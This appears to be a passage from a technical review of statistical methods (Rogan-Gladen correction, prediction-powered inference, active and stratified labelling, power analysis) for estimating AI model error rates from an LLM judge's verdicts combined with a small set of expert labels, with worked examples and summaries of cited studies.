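Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for model judges, with an interval that Lang and Reiczigel designed for medical tests in 2014. Their interval uses the same variance formula but adds one success and one failure to the counts behind the sensitivity and the specificity, and about two of each to the pool. It also shifts the centre slightly. In the example, the sensitivity becomes 23/38 and the specificity 161/166, and the interval runs from 10.5% to 22.1%. The adjustment matters more in small samples. If the judge had caught every wrong answer in the labelled sample, the unadjusted formula would treat its sensitivity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

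Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The judge caught 70% of the wrong answers and passed 90% of the correct ones. The 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates they tried, from 0% to 100%. Intervals from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate in most of these cases.

They also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between wrong and acceptable answers. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio is approximately

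acceptable/wrong = (1/share flagged − 1) × √(false-alarm rate/miss rate)

In the example this ratio is about 1.8, or 129 acceptable answers and 71 wrong ones, which would reduce the margin from 5.7 to 5.1 points. But an expert has to read the answers to find out which are wrong, and at an error rate of 18% would have to read about 390 to find 71 wrong ones. The rule is therefore useful mainly to a developer who already has a stock of labelled answers or can plant known errors.

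### Why PPI is more precise on a shared population

The Rogan-Gladen estimate uses the labelled sample only to measure the judge, so it seems to ignore the experts' 18%. Fiedler shows that it can be rewritten in the same form as PPI++, with a weight of 1/J on the judge's verdicts:

18% + (1/0.587) × (12% − 13%) = 16.3%

The Rogan-Gladen weight is therefore 1.70, compared with 1 for plain PPI and 0.75 for PPI++. In the example, the Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the expert labels alone because any weight above 1.5 is worse than using no judge.

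Chen and colleagues proved algebraically that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled sample and the pool come from the same population, unless the judge is perfect. In large samples, the parabola that relates the variance to the weight also explains this result. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is at most a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1. The Rogan-Gladen weight is above 1 for an imperfect judge that does better than chance, so it is further from the best weight than PPI's weight of 1.

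With a very large pool, the Rogan-Gladen estimate improves on the expert labels alone only if ρ², the squared correlation between the judge and the experts, is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are below about 85%, the judge cannot help at any error rate. At 90% each, the judge helps only when the true error rate is between 17% and 83%. Many models that developers want to evaluate have error rates below 17%.

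Chen and colleagues also compared the corrections on the chatbot votes that they used to test raw verdicts, with the same two judges. The votes came from the website Chatbot Arena and covered three pairs of models, each consisting of Claude Opus 4 and a competitor, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. In each random split, 10% of the votes served as expert labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

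| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the human win rate, but an interval 76 points wide gives very little information. The judges were poor, with estimated values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the formula multiplied chance errors by a factor of 2 to 7. None of the corrections helped much here. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the standard formula.

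Lee and colleagues got better results with Rogan-Gladen on older Arena data. They estimated win rates for six chatbots, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels. Their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and had coverage of 95% to 99%. These chatbots differed more in quality, so their answers were probably easier to judge.

A developer can model the judge's sensitivity and specificity without losing precision by estimating them together with the error rate. The *maximum likelihood* estimates are the three values that make the observed counts in the labelled sample and the pool most probable. In the example, they are a sensitivity of 59.0%, a specificity of 97.8% and an error rate of 17.25%, the same rate as PPI++. Rogan-Gladen fixes the two judge rates at their sample values, so a one-point difference in the flag rate must be explained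 entirely by a difference in the error rate. Under maximum likelihood, chance variation in the judge's mistakes can explain part of it. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, and its Arena intervals were about as wide.

### Reusing old labels for a new model

All these comparisons assume that the labelled answers come from the model under test. Developers release new models often and would like to reuse their old expert labels, and Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when they do.

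Suppose a new model has a true error rate of 30%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. The judge will then flag about 20% of its answers. Combining this figure with the 200 old labels gives:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimated error rate (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old expert labels alone | 0 | 18.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.75 | 23.3% |
| PPI | 1 | 25.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.70 | 30.0% |

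PPI adds back the 5 points by which the judge underestimated the old model's error rate, but the judge underestimates the new model's by 10 points. PPI++ is further off because it gives less weight to the judge's verdicts, which are the only data about the new model. Its weight of 0.75 was best when any difference in flags between the two sets was due to chance, but here most of the difference is real.

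Each method assumes that something different stays constant. PPI needs the judge's average error to be the same for both models. The chain rule estimate needs the share of wrong answers among passed answers to stay the same, but in the example it rises from 8% to 15%. Rogan-Gladen needs only the sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where true accuracy was 50% in the pool and between 25% and 75% in the labelled sample. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen was unbiased whenever the two accuracies differed.

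The reused labels give a less precise estimate than new ones would. The margin for the new model is 8.7 points, about what 106 new expert labels would give without a judge, but the developer did not have to pay for any new labels.

Medical researchers rely on this property. Rosin and colleagues explain that laboratories often measure the sensitivity of a COVID antibody test on blood from patients with a confirmed infection, and its specificity on blood drawn in 2019 or earlier, before almost anyone could have had the disease. Neither group resembles the general population, so PPI's correction would be meaningless.

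*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate how many scientific papers a language model wrote. It measures its detector's false-alarm rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. There is no comparable set of papers known to be machine-written, so the calculation assumes the detector catches every machine-written paper. If it misses some, the estimate is too low. The false-alarm rate could also have changed since 2022 if people now write differently.

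### Do a judge's error rates carry over?

The sensitivity and specificity may themselves change from one model to the next. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which are harder for the judge to catch, and judges tend to pass the mistakes they would have made themselves. If the two rates change, the bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

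where J is the old value. In the example with a true rate of 30%, suppose the judge catches 51% of the new model's errors instead of 61%. The estimate is then about 5 points too low. If instead the specificity falls by 5 points, the estimate is 6 points too high.

Fiedler tested how well calibration transfers between two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. An answer key supplied the true labels. One version of Rogan-Gladen used labels from Qwen's answers to correct both models, as a developer might when a new model replaces an old one. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

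| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels only | Rogan-Gladen, labels from both | PPI++, labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

PPI++ had as many labels in total as the shared version of Rogan-Gladen, half of them from each model. Rogan-Gladen with separate labels had twice as many.

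Sharing the labels gave a worse comparison than the raw verdicts did in all four subjects. When the judge's error rates are assumed to be the same for both models, the false-alarm terms cancel, and the estimated difference is the raw difference divided by J. This correction can never reverse the sign of a comparison, and if the judge favours the wrong model, it increases that model's apparent lead. In biology, the 95% interval put Gemma between 19 and 49 points behind, although it was actually almost 5 points ahead.

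Separate labels removed this bias, but the biology interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09, so Rogan-Gladen magnified every chance error about elevenfold. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. With a judge this weak, PPI++ gives the verdicts little weight and stays close to the average of the labels, so the overestimate probably came from an unlucky random split of the questions. All of the methods used that same split.

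Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing labels. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing, as in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, but a small difference is not enough to justify it. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still showed Gemma significantly behind when the two models were practically tied. J also stays the same when sensitivity and specificity change by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the example, if sensitivity rose by 5 points and specificity fell by 5, the estimated error rate would be 8.5 points too high. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately between models.

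These checks require expert labels on the new model's outputs, which reduces the number of labels saved. Once a developer has those labels, PPI++ can use them directly. Reusing the estimated sensitivity and specificity makes most sense for a long series of similar models, if the developer occasionally checks that neither rate has changed.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

If the developer in the example knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the margin would be 1.1 points, compared with 4.0 for PPI++. Almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating the two rates. Assuming values for them is risky, however, because if the assumed false-alarm rate is one percentage point too low, the estimated error rate is about 1.4 points too high, which is more than the 1.1-point margin.

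Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a compromise. They use maximum likelihood but restrict the judge's two rates to plausible ranges:

1. From the labelled sample, compute a range for the sensitivity and another for the false-alarm rate. The default is a 75% credible interval, which contains the rate with 75% probability under a prior that treats all values as equally likely.
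2. Find the error rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best fit all the counts, with the last two confined to their ranges.

In the running example, the ranges are roughly 51% to 70% for the sensitivity and 1.6% to 4.5% for the false-alarm rate. The unrestricted estimates, 59.0% and 2.2%, are inside these ranges, so the estimated error rate stays at 17.25%. The restriction matters when there are so few labels that the best fit would otherwise give the judge an implausible sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

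Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from a chatbot. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, about as much as 10% more labels would. A second version groups the answers by the judge's stated confidence and gives each group its own ranges. It reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

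The restriction introduces bias if a range excludes the true value. Shen and colleagues prove that, for fixed assumed values, this bias remains however much data the developer collects, while the advantage in variance disappears. The unrestricted method therefore eventually becomes more accurate. They also show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate causes more bias than an equal mistake about the sensitivity. At an error rate of 5%, it causes 19 times as much. Their theory does not apply to ranges computed from the same labels as the estimate, so it does not guarantee the coverage of a confidence interval.

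### Testing whether a model is good enough

Some developers need only a decision, such as whether a model's error rate is below 25%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) translates that limit into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. The example's judge would flag 0.611 × 25% + 0.024 × 75%, or 17.1%, of the answers from a model with a 25% error rate. The developer then lowers this limit to allow for chance errors in the pool and in the judge's two estimated rates. For a test that wrongly approves a bad model at most 5% of the time, the allowance is 1.645 standard errors, or 3.7 points. The final limit is 13.4%, and the judge flagged 12%, so the model passes.

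The abstract describes the 5% guarantee as valid in finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn about very small labelled samples and rare failures. If only 1% of answers were wrong, 200 labels would contain about two wrong answers, far too few to estimate a sensitivity.

They also derive the condition under which the test is more likely to approve a good model than a test using the expert labels alone. For a true error rate of 18% and a limit of 25%, J² must exceed 0.67 with the judge's current error rates, but it is only 0.34. The developer should therefore test with the 200 labels alone or with PPI++.

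In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, tests based on PPI were usually more likely than the new test to approve good models. An idealised version that knew the judge's exact rates did better than both. Feng and colleagues present their test partly as a diagnostic tool, since it shows how good a judge must be before it is worth using. In one comparison, combining the verdicts from several prompts gave the judge higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than either of two single prompts.

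### An application: do AI reviewers repeat one another?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One question was how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism. Answering it meant comparing 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to check by hand. The researchers labelled 164 pairs themselves, had GPT-5.4 judge all the pairs, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. On the labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The corrected shares of matching pairs, with 95% intervals, were:

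| Pair of reviewers | Same criticism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI model | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

PPI would have been the wrong method here. The published percentages imply that about 70 of the 164 labelled pairs matched, or 43%, far more than in any row of the table. The judge flagged slightly too few matches on these labelled pairs, so PPI would have raised its match rate for pairs of human criticisms. But matches are rare among pairs of human criticisms, so false alarms outnumber misses and the rate should be lowered. Rogan-Gladen's corrected rate of 3.4% implies that the judge flagged about 6% of these pairs, which PPI would have raised to almost 10%.

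The interval for two humans reaches zero despite the huge number of judged pairs because the false-alarm rate is estimated from only about 94 non-matching pairs. The judge wrongly flagged 3 of them, but the true rate could easily be 6%, in which case all the apparent matches between human reviewers could be mistakes. Under the rule from Lee and colleagues, a better set of 164 labels for this row would have had about eight non-matching pairs for every matching one, which would have cut the margin from roughly 4 points to a little over 3.

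The finding that AI reviewers overlap more with one another than humans do is more secure. If the judge has the same error rates on AI pairs and human pairs, the uncertain false-alarm rate cancels from the difference. AI models may write in similar ways, which could lead the judge to match criticisms that differ in substance. But this would explain the whole gap only if the judge's false-alarm rate were about 15 percentage points higher for AI pairs than for human pairs.

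## Which items should the experts label?

In the running example, the experts confirmed the judge's verdict on 182 of the 200 answers they read. If the developer had known which answers the judge was likely to get wrong, they could have given the experts more of those to read. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) show how to choose answers this way without biasing the estimate. They call the method active inference.

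### Unequal chances and weighted corrections

The developer gives every answer in the pool its own labelling probability, p, and then draws a random number for each answer to decide whether an expert reads it. With M answers in the pool, the estimate is the AIPW formula with the raw verdict as the prediction:

active estimate = average over all M answers of [F + (R/p) × (Y − F)]

As before, R is 1 for an answer with an expert label and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p makes up for the unequal chances of labeling by giving more weight to an expert's correction on an answer with a low p.

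The estimate is unbiased. For an answer with verdict F and expert label Y, R equals 1 with probability p, so R/p averages p × (1/p) = 1 over repeated draws. The answer therefore contributes F + (Y − F) = Y on average, and the whole estimate averages to the share of answers that experts would call wrong. As with PPI, the judge need not be accurate, but every p must be known and greater than zero. If every answer has the same p, the method reduces to PPI.

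### The best labelling probabilities

Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the estimate as

variance = [Var(Y) + average of (Y − F)² × (1/p − 1)] / M

Only the terms (Y − F)²/p depend on how the developer spreads the labels. Let e² be the squared error the developer expects on an answer before an expert reads it. A small increase in p reduces that answer's expected term, e²/p, at a rate of e²/p². If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, the developer could lower the variance by moving some labelling probability from the second to the first. The rate is therefore the same for every answer at the best allocation, so p is proportional to e, the judge's root-mean-square error on that answer.

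For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared error is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. The best p is then proportional to the *square root* of the judge's error rate. Suppose a different pool contains 9,000 routine answers, of which the judge gets 2% wrong, and 1,000 difficult ones, of which it gets 40% wrong. The developer can afford 200 labels. The table compares four ways to spend them:

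| Labelling probability | Routine answers labelled | Difficult answers labelled | Variance of the correction, relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 180 | 20 | 100% |
| Proportional to the square root of the error rate | 134 | 66 | 63% |
| Proportional to the error rate | 62 | 138 | 100% |
| Halfway between uniform and proportional to the error rate | 121 | 79 | 64% |

The best rule cuts the correction's variance by about 37%, so 200 labels are as useful as 320 under uniform sampling. The judge is 20 times as likely to be wrong on a difficult answer as on a routine one, but the best rule makes an expert only about 4.5 times as likely to read it. Labelling in proportion to the error rate selects too many difficult answers. The gain on those answers is exactly cancelled by the loss on the routine ones, so this rule is no better than uniform sampling, whatever the error rates are.

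The smallest possible variance of the correction, as a fraction of its variance under uniform sampling, is (average of e)²/(average of e²). There is no gain if the judge is equally unreliable everywhere. In the running example, the experts overturned 15% of the judge's flags and 8% of its passes. A developer who knew only the verdict on each answer would reduce the correction's variance by less than 2%. Active inference needs a more detailed signal than the verdict, such as the judge's confidence.

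### Why not just label the most doubtful answers?

A developer might skip the random draw and send the experts the 200 answers on which the judge's verdicts seem least certain. Every other answer would then have zero probability of being labelled, so no weighting of the labelled answers could make them represent the rest.

Suppose all the judge's mistakes in the pool above are misses, so the estimated error rate is 5.8 points too low. The experts read 200 of the difficult answers and find 80 misses. If the developer only replaces those 80 verdicts, the rate rises by 0.8 points and is still 5 points too low. If the developer instead treats the 200 answers as a random sample and applies PPI, the rate rises by 40 points. The developer cannot tell from the labels how far off either figure is, because no expert has read a routine answer. A fixed threshold, such as sending every answer with a confidence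 below 80% to an expert, has the same flaw.

A small labelling probability is enough to restore the guarantee. If each routine answer has a 1 in 200 chance of selection, the experts read about 45 of them, and each mistake they find counts as 200 in the estimate.

### From confidence scores to a labelling plan

In practice, the developer doesn't know the judge's error rate on each answer and has to approximate it. When all the answers are available at the start, Zrnic and Candès proceed as follows:

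1. Give each answer an uncertainty score. If the judge reports a probability q that the answer is wrong, the score is 2 × min(q, 1 − q), which is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 at even odds. For numerical grades, train a second model on older labelled data to predict the size of the judge's error.
2. Scale the scores so that they add up to the number of labels the developer can afford.
3. Mix the result with uniform sampling: p = (1 − τ) × scaled score + τ × labels/M, where τ (tau) is between 0 and 1.
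4. Draw a random number for each answer and collect the chosen labels.
5. Compute the estimate, and take its standard error from the spread of the M terms F + (R/p) × (Y − F).

The number of labels is itself random. A plan for 200 will usually produce between about 170 and 230.

For a yes-or-no judge with accurate probabilities, the score in step 1 is proportional to the error rate rather than its square root, so sampling by this score alone would do no better than uniform sampling. The mixing in step 3 recovers most of the gain, as the last row of the table shows for τ = 0.5.

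Mixing also protects against an overconfident judge. Suppose the judge's estimated error rate on the routine answers in the example is 0.02%, when the true rate is 2%. Without mixing, each routine answer would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, and the experts would read about one of them. In roughly 98% of samples they would find no mistake among the routine answers, so the estimate would miss 180 mistakes and the interval would not reflect the omission. In the other 2% they would find one mistake, which would count as 10,000 and raise the estimate by 100 percentage points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the correction's variance would be about 60 times that of uniform sampling.

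With τ = 0.5, every item's labelling probability is at least half what it would be under uniform sampling, so the correction's variance can at most double, however bad the scores are. With the overconfident judge above, the variance is 26% lower than under uniform sampling. Zrnic and Candès tune τ on older labelled data when they have some.

They also describe a sequential version for developers who start without a good predictor. It goes through the answers in turn, decides at random whether to label each one, and retrains the predictor after every batch of new labels. The model and the labelling probability for each answer depend only on earlier answers, so the proof for a single answer still applies at each step. The interval also requires the model and the sampling rule to stabilize as labels accumulate. To avoid running out of labels early, the algorithm makes them available at an even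 rate, and occasionally uses any surplus regardless of the uncertainty scores.

### How many labels this saved

Zrnic and Candès tested the batch version on three data sets. In a Pew Research Center survey, a model predicted from people's age, education, party and other background whether they approved of each candidate's political messaging after the 2020 US election. The other tests used census records and protein structures. The table shows the labels that active inference saved at equal interval width:

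| Target | Saved against the classical estimate | Saved against PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between a chemical modification of proteins and lack of fixed structure | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

Most of the reduction in expert labels usually comes from using the model's predictions rather than from choosing which items to label. Where the classical estimate needed 100 answers about Biden, PPI needed about 20 and active inference about 15. The census data are the exception, probably because the model's errors in predicting income varied much more from person to person.

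None of these tests involved a judge grading a language model's answers. A model trained on thousands of similar survey responses may also be better than a judge at predicting its own errors.

Active inference can need more labels than PPI when its predictor is poor. This happened in a second Pew experiment, when the researchers trained the initial model on only 10 responses and did not update it. When they retrained the model after every 100 new responses, active inference needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than PPI.

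### Can a language model's stated confidence guide the choice?

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models that label text. The model gives each text a label, then estimates the probability that the label is correct. The method, confidence-driven inference, uses these probabilities to choose which texts people should label. It reduced the number of human labels by over 25% in each of three settings: politeness, stance on global warming and political bias.

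A model's stated confidence can mislead if the developer uses it directly to choose which texts to label. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) took GPT-4o's labels and confidences from that study and made the probability of labelling each text proportional to one minus the confidence. The resulting intervals were often wide because the model was overconfident. This rule also breaks the guarantee, because experts would never label a text with a stated confidence of 100%.

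Li and colleagues propose a way to choose how far to move from active towards uniform sampling:

1. Label an initial batch of items and use it to estimate how the predictor's squared error varies. These labels count towards the budget.
2. Consider a range of sampling rules between the two extremes. The recommended range raises the active probabilities to a power between 1 (active) and 0 (uniform), then rescales them to fit the budget.
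3. Assume that the estimated errors may be wrong by up to a set amount, and choose the rule with the smallest variance in the worst case. The larger this amount, the closer the rule is to uniform.

Taking the square root of the scores (a power of one half) is the best possible rule if the scores match the true error rates of yes-or-no verdicts, which may explain why this range of powers outperformed two alternatives on the Pew data.

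In tests on political bias, politeness and misinformation, the robust method was almost never worse than either uniform or active sampling, and sometimes much better than both. Li and colleagues say in the abstract that it is never worse than uniform sampling, but their theorem holds only for large samples and only if the developer estimates the best mix correctly. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the amount of error allowed in step 3.

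### Sorting answers into groups first

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use a coarser approach. Before any labelling, the developer divides the answers into groups, or strata, and sets the number of labels to draw from each. The developer then applies PPI++ within each stratum, with a separate weight on the judge, and combines the estimates in proportion to the strata's sizes. This suits a judge that is accurate on questions with one right answer but poor on open-ended ones. Fisch and colleagues prove that, when estimating an average from a large sample, stratifying gives a variance no higher than that of PPI++, even without separate weights or a special allocation of labels.

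If all the judge's mistakes are misses and its verdicts get full weight, labelling exactly 180 routine and 20 difficult answers from the earlier pool cuts the correction's variance by 24% compared with drawing 200 at random from the whole pool, because the mix no longer varies by chance. The best allocation, 144 routine and 56 difficult, cuts it by 44%. This split differs slightly from the earlier 134 and 66 because, with a fixed number of labels per stratum, the variance depends on how much the judge's errors vary within each stratum, not on their average.

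An even simpler design may be hard to improve on. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, had people label the same share of each group, and averaged the human labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge's scores affect only which answers people label. They compared this design with more elaborate methods on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, usually labelling a quarter of the items.

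Adding the best linear correction within each group reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because answers in the same group have nearly the same score. With a yes-or-no judge and two groups, the correction would not reduce the error at all, because every answer in a group has the same verdict.

Labeling some kinds of answers more heavily than others had mixed results. On the question-answering systems, an adapted version of robust sampling beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple stratified average for only 4. Liu and colleagues also used a first round of labels to decide how many more each group should get, and made these numbers less extreme to allow for noise. This beat an allocation based on scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight preference comparisons. Unequal allocation increased the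 error when the judge was confident about answers on which human verdicts varied.

Reusing the first-round labels in the final estimate can bias it. If the first round happens to find no errors in a group, the group seems uniform and gets few further labels, so its estimate stays low. If the first round finds too many errors, the group gets more labels, which dilute the excess. The overall estimate therefore tends to be too low when errors are rare. In the question-answering tests, the usual 95% intervals from the pooled labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

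The evidence favours the simple stratified average for a first evaluation. A developer has reason to use a more complex method if earlier labels from a similar task show that the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes.

### The best items depend on the target

The square-root rule is for estimating an average. For the slope of a regression, Zrnic and Candès multiply each item's expected error by its influence on the slope. For example, to estimate how error rates change with answer length, experts should read more of the very short and very long answers.

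In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) study targets that compare items with one another, such as the average gap between the quality scores of two random answers. If the judge moves an answer from just below the middle of the scale to just above it, the answer's average distance from the others barely changes, so an expert label there adds little. The estimator multiplies the weights of the two answers in a pair, which makes tiny labelling probabilities especially harmful. The researchers therefore mix in 30% uniform sampling and divide by the total weight drawn instead of its expected value.

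Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, use the data to choose a smooth curve that maps each item's uncertainty score to its probability of being labelled. Their method, OPAL, picks the curve that gives the target estimate the smallest estimated variance. Because the curve is smooth, a few bad scores have little effect on the labelling probabilities.

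Ma and Candès tested OPAL on odds ratios, which compare how common something is in two groups. In one test, they used data from 19,596 patients with chest X-rays to estimate how much more common an enlarged heart is among patients over 40 than among younger ones. The effective sample size was almost three times the number of labels. Much of this gain probably came from balancing the age groups. Only a fifth of the patients were under 40, so with uniform sampling they would account for about 88% of the variance. Giving the younger group 58% of the labels would nearly double the effective sample size, even without any predictions.

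In another test, a language model classified headlines by their stance on global warming. OPAL with a plan fixed in advance was more precise than standard active inference that kept updating its plan. In the fourth test, on proteins, both methods sometimes had coverage below the intended 90% with fewer than 500 labels.

### Choosing which models to compare

Public leaderboards choose *pairs of models*. A visitor submits a prompt, the site picks two models to answer it, and the visitor votes for the better reply. These sites often favour pairs that are close in rank or near the top, but they still have too few votes for precise rankings. On the mathematics leaderboard of the website Arena in October 2026, the confidence set for the top model's rank ran from 1 to 29.

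*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the leaderboard site would choose that pair of models. Leaderboards usually give each model one score and assume that the difference between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other. Real preferences do not fit this assumption exactly, so without this correction the ranking depends partly on which pairs the site shows most often.

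The paper simulated 10,000 votes on ten models, with another model standing in for the voters. Under every policy, the site chose one pair in ten uniformly at random. The table shows the lowest coverage of 90% intervals across all 45 differences between two models' scores:

| How the site chooses pairs | PPI++ | Votes alone, unweighted | Weighted votes and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five leading models | 0% | 40% | 88% |
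| Pairs with similar scores | 0% | 50% | 88% |
| Leading models three times as often | 17% | 72% | 88% |
| Nearly uniform | 86% | 88% | 87% |

Adaptive choice and the judge both helped identify the best model. With votes alone, the method correctly certified the winner in 38% of trials under uniform sampling and in 52% when the site focused on models that might still be the best. Adding the judge's verdicts raised this to 74%.

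A judge can also reduce how often the site has to show expensive or weak models. In a separate simulation, a judge that knew the true preference probabilities cut the cost of running the models by 53% at the same precision. A mediocre judge saved 14%, and an uninformative one saved almost nothing. The saving is limited because people's preferences are noisy, so even an excellent judge can't predict every vote. The paper proves that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator can estimate that pair's win rate with an error that shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of votes.

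## How many expert labels does the correction save?

A developer usually has to book the experts before anyone has labelled an answer, so it helps to know in advance how many labels the judge will save. With a very large pool, the variance of the power-tuned estimate is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the experts' average, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and expert labels. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the developer needs (1 − ρ²) times as many labels for the same precision, and the share saved is ρ².

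Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend this as a rule of thumb:

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of labels saved (ρ²) | Labels needed to match 200 without a judge | Effective sample size of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 182 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 150 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 102 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 38 | 1,053 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 is hardly worth setting up. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.67 and saves about 45% of the expert labels.

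### Planning a study

A limited pool reduces the saving. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, links the quantities in an equation that can be solved for the number of labels:

labels needed = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/M)

Here n* is the number of expert labels the study would need without a judge, and M is the number of answers the judge reads, including the labelled ones. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 judged answers the study needs 65 expert labels, and with 400 it needs 93. It can never need fewer than 60, however many answers the judge reads.

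Suppose the developer in the running example wants to show that the model's error rate is below 25%. If the true rate is 18%, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for n* is

n* = Var(Y) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference)²

which gives 0.1476 × 7.85/0.07², or 237 labels. With the judge, 132 are enough.

The weak point of any such plan is the value of ρ². Kim suggests estimating it from a pilot study, but a small pilot gives a very imprecise estimate when errors are uncommon. A pilot of 50 answers would contain about nine wrong ones, and its 95% interval for ρ² would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Even with the 200 labels in the example, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.6. If the developer plans for 0.45 and the true value is 0.2, 110 labels will give the precision of about 138 labels instead of the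 planned 200. Planning with a value near the lower end of the interval is safer.

A value from one grading criterion may not apply to another. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria.

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity from earlier work, they can calculate ρ² for any error rate they expect. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is the product of two differences:

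ρ² = (flag rate on wrong answers − flag rate on acceptable ones) × (share wrong among flagged answers − share wrong among passed ones)

In the example, this is 0.587 × 0.766 = 0.45. The first difference is Youden's J, which belongs to the judge, but the second depends on how common errors are. The same judge would save these shares of the labels on models with other error rates:

| True error rate | 1% | 5% | 18% | 30% | 50% |
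|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels saved | 12% | 32% | 45% | 45% | 40% |

At an error rate of 1%, about 80% of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a flag is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

### How well the rule predicts the saving

Chen, Guo and Li tested their formulas on three biomedical data sets. They used one part of each data set to train predictors, a second to estimate ρ² and plan the study, and a third to check whether the planned study would have worked. The table shows one predictor for each:

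| Target | Pool | ρ² | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.26 | 187 | 142 | 24% |
| Difference between the shares of two types of pancreas cell | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 | 61% |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 | 3% |

The rule works well for blood pressure. For the pancreas cells it predicts a saving of 98%, but the pool of unlabelled cells was too small to achieve that. Even with a perfect predictor, an unlabelled cell counts for no more than a labelled one, so a study that needs 785 labels and has a pool of 500 must still collect 285. In the melanoma data, the predictor ranked images by risk fairly well, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. All three plans reached 81% to 84% power in the held-out data, meeting their target of 80%.

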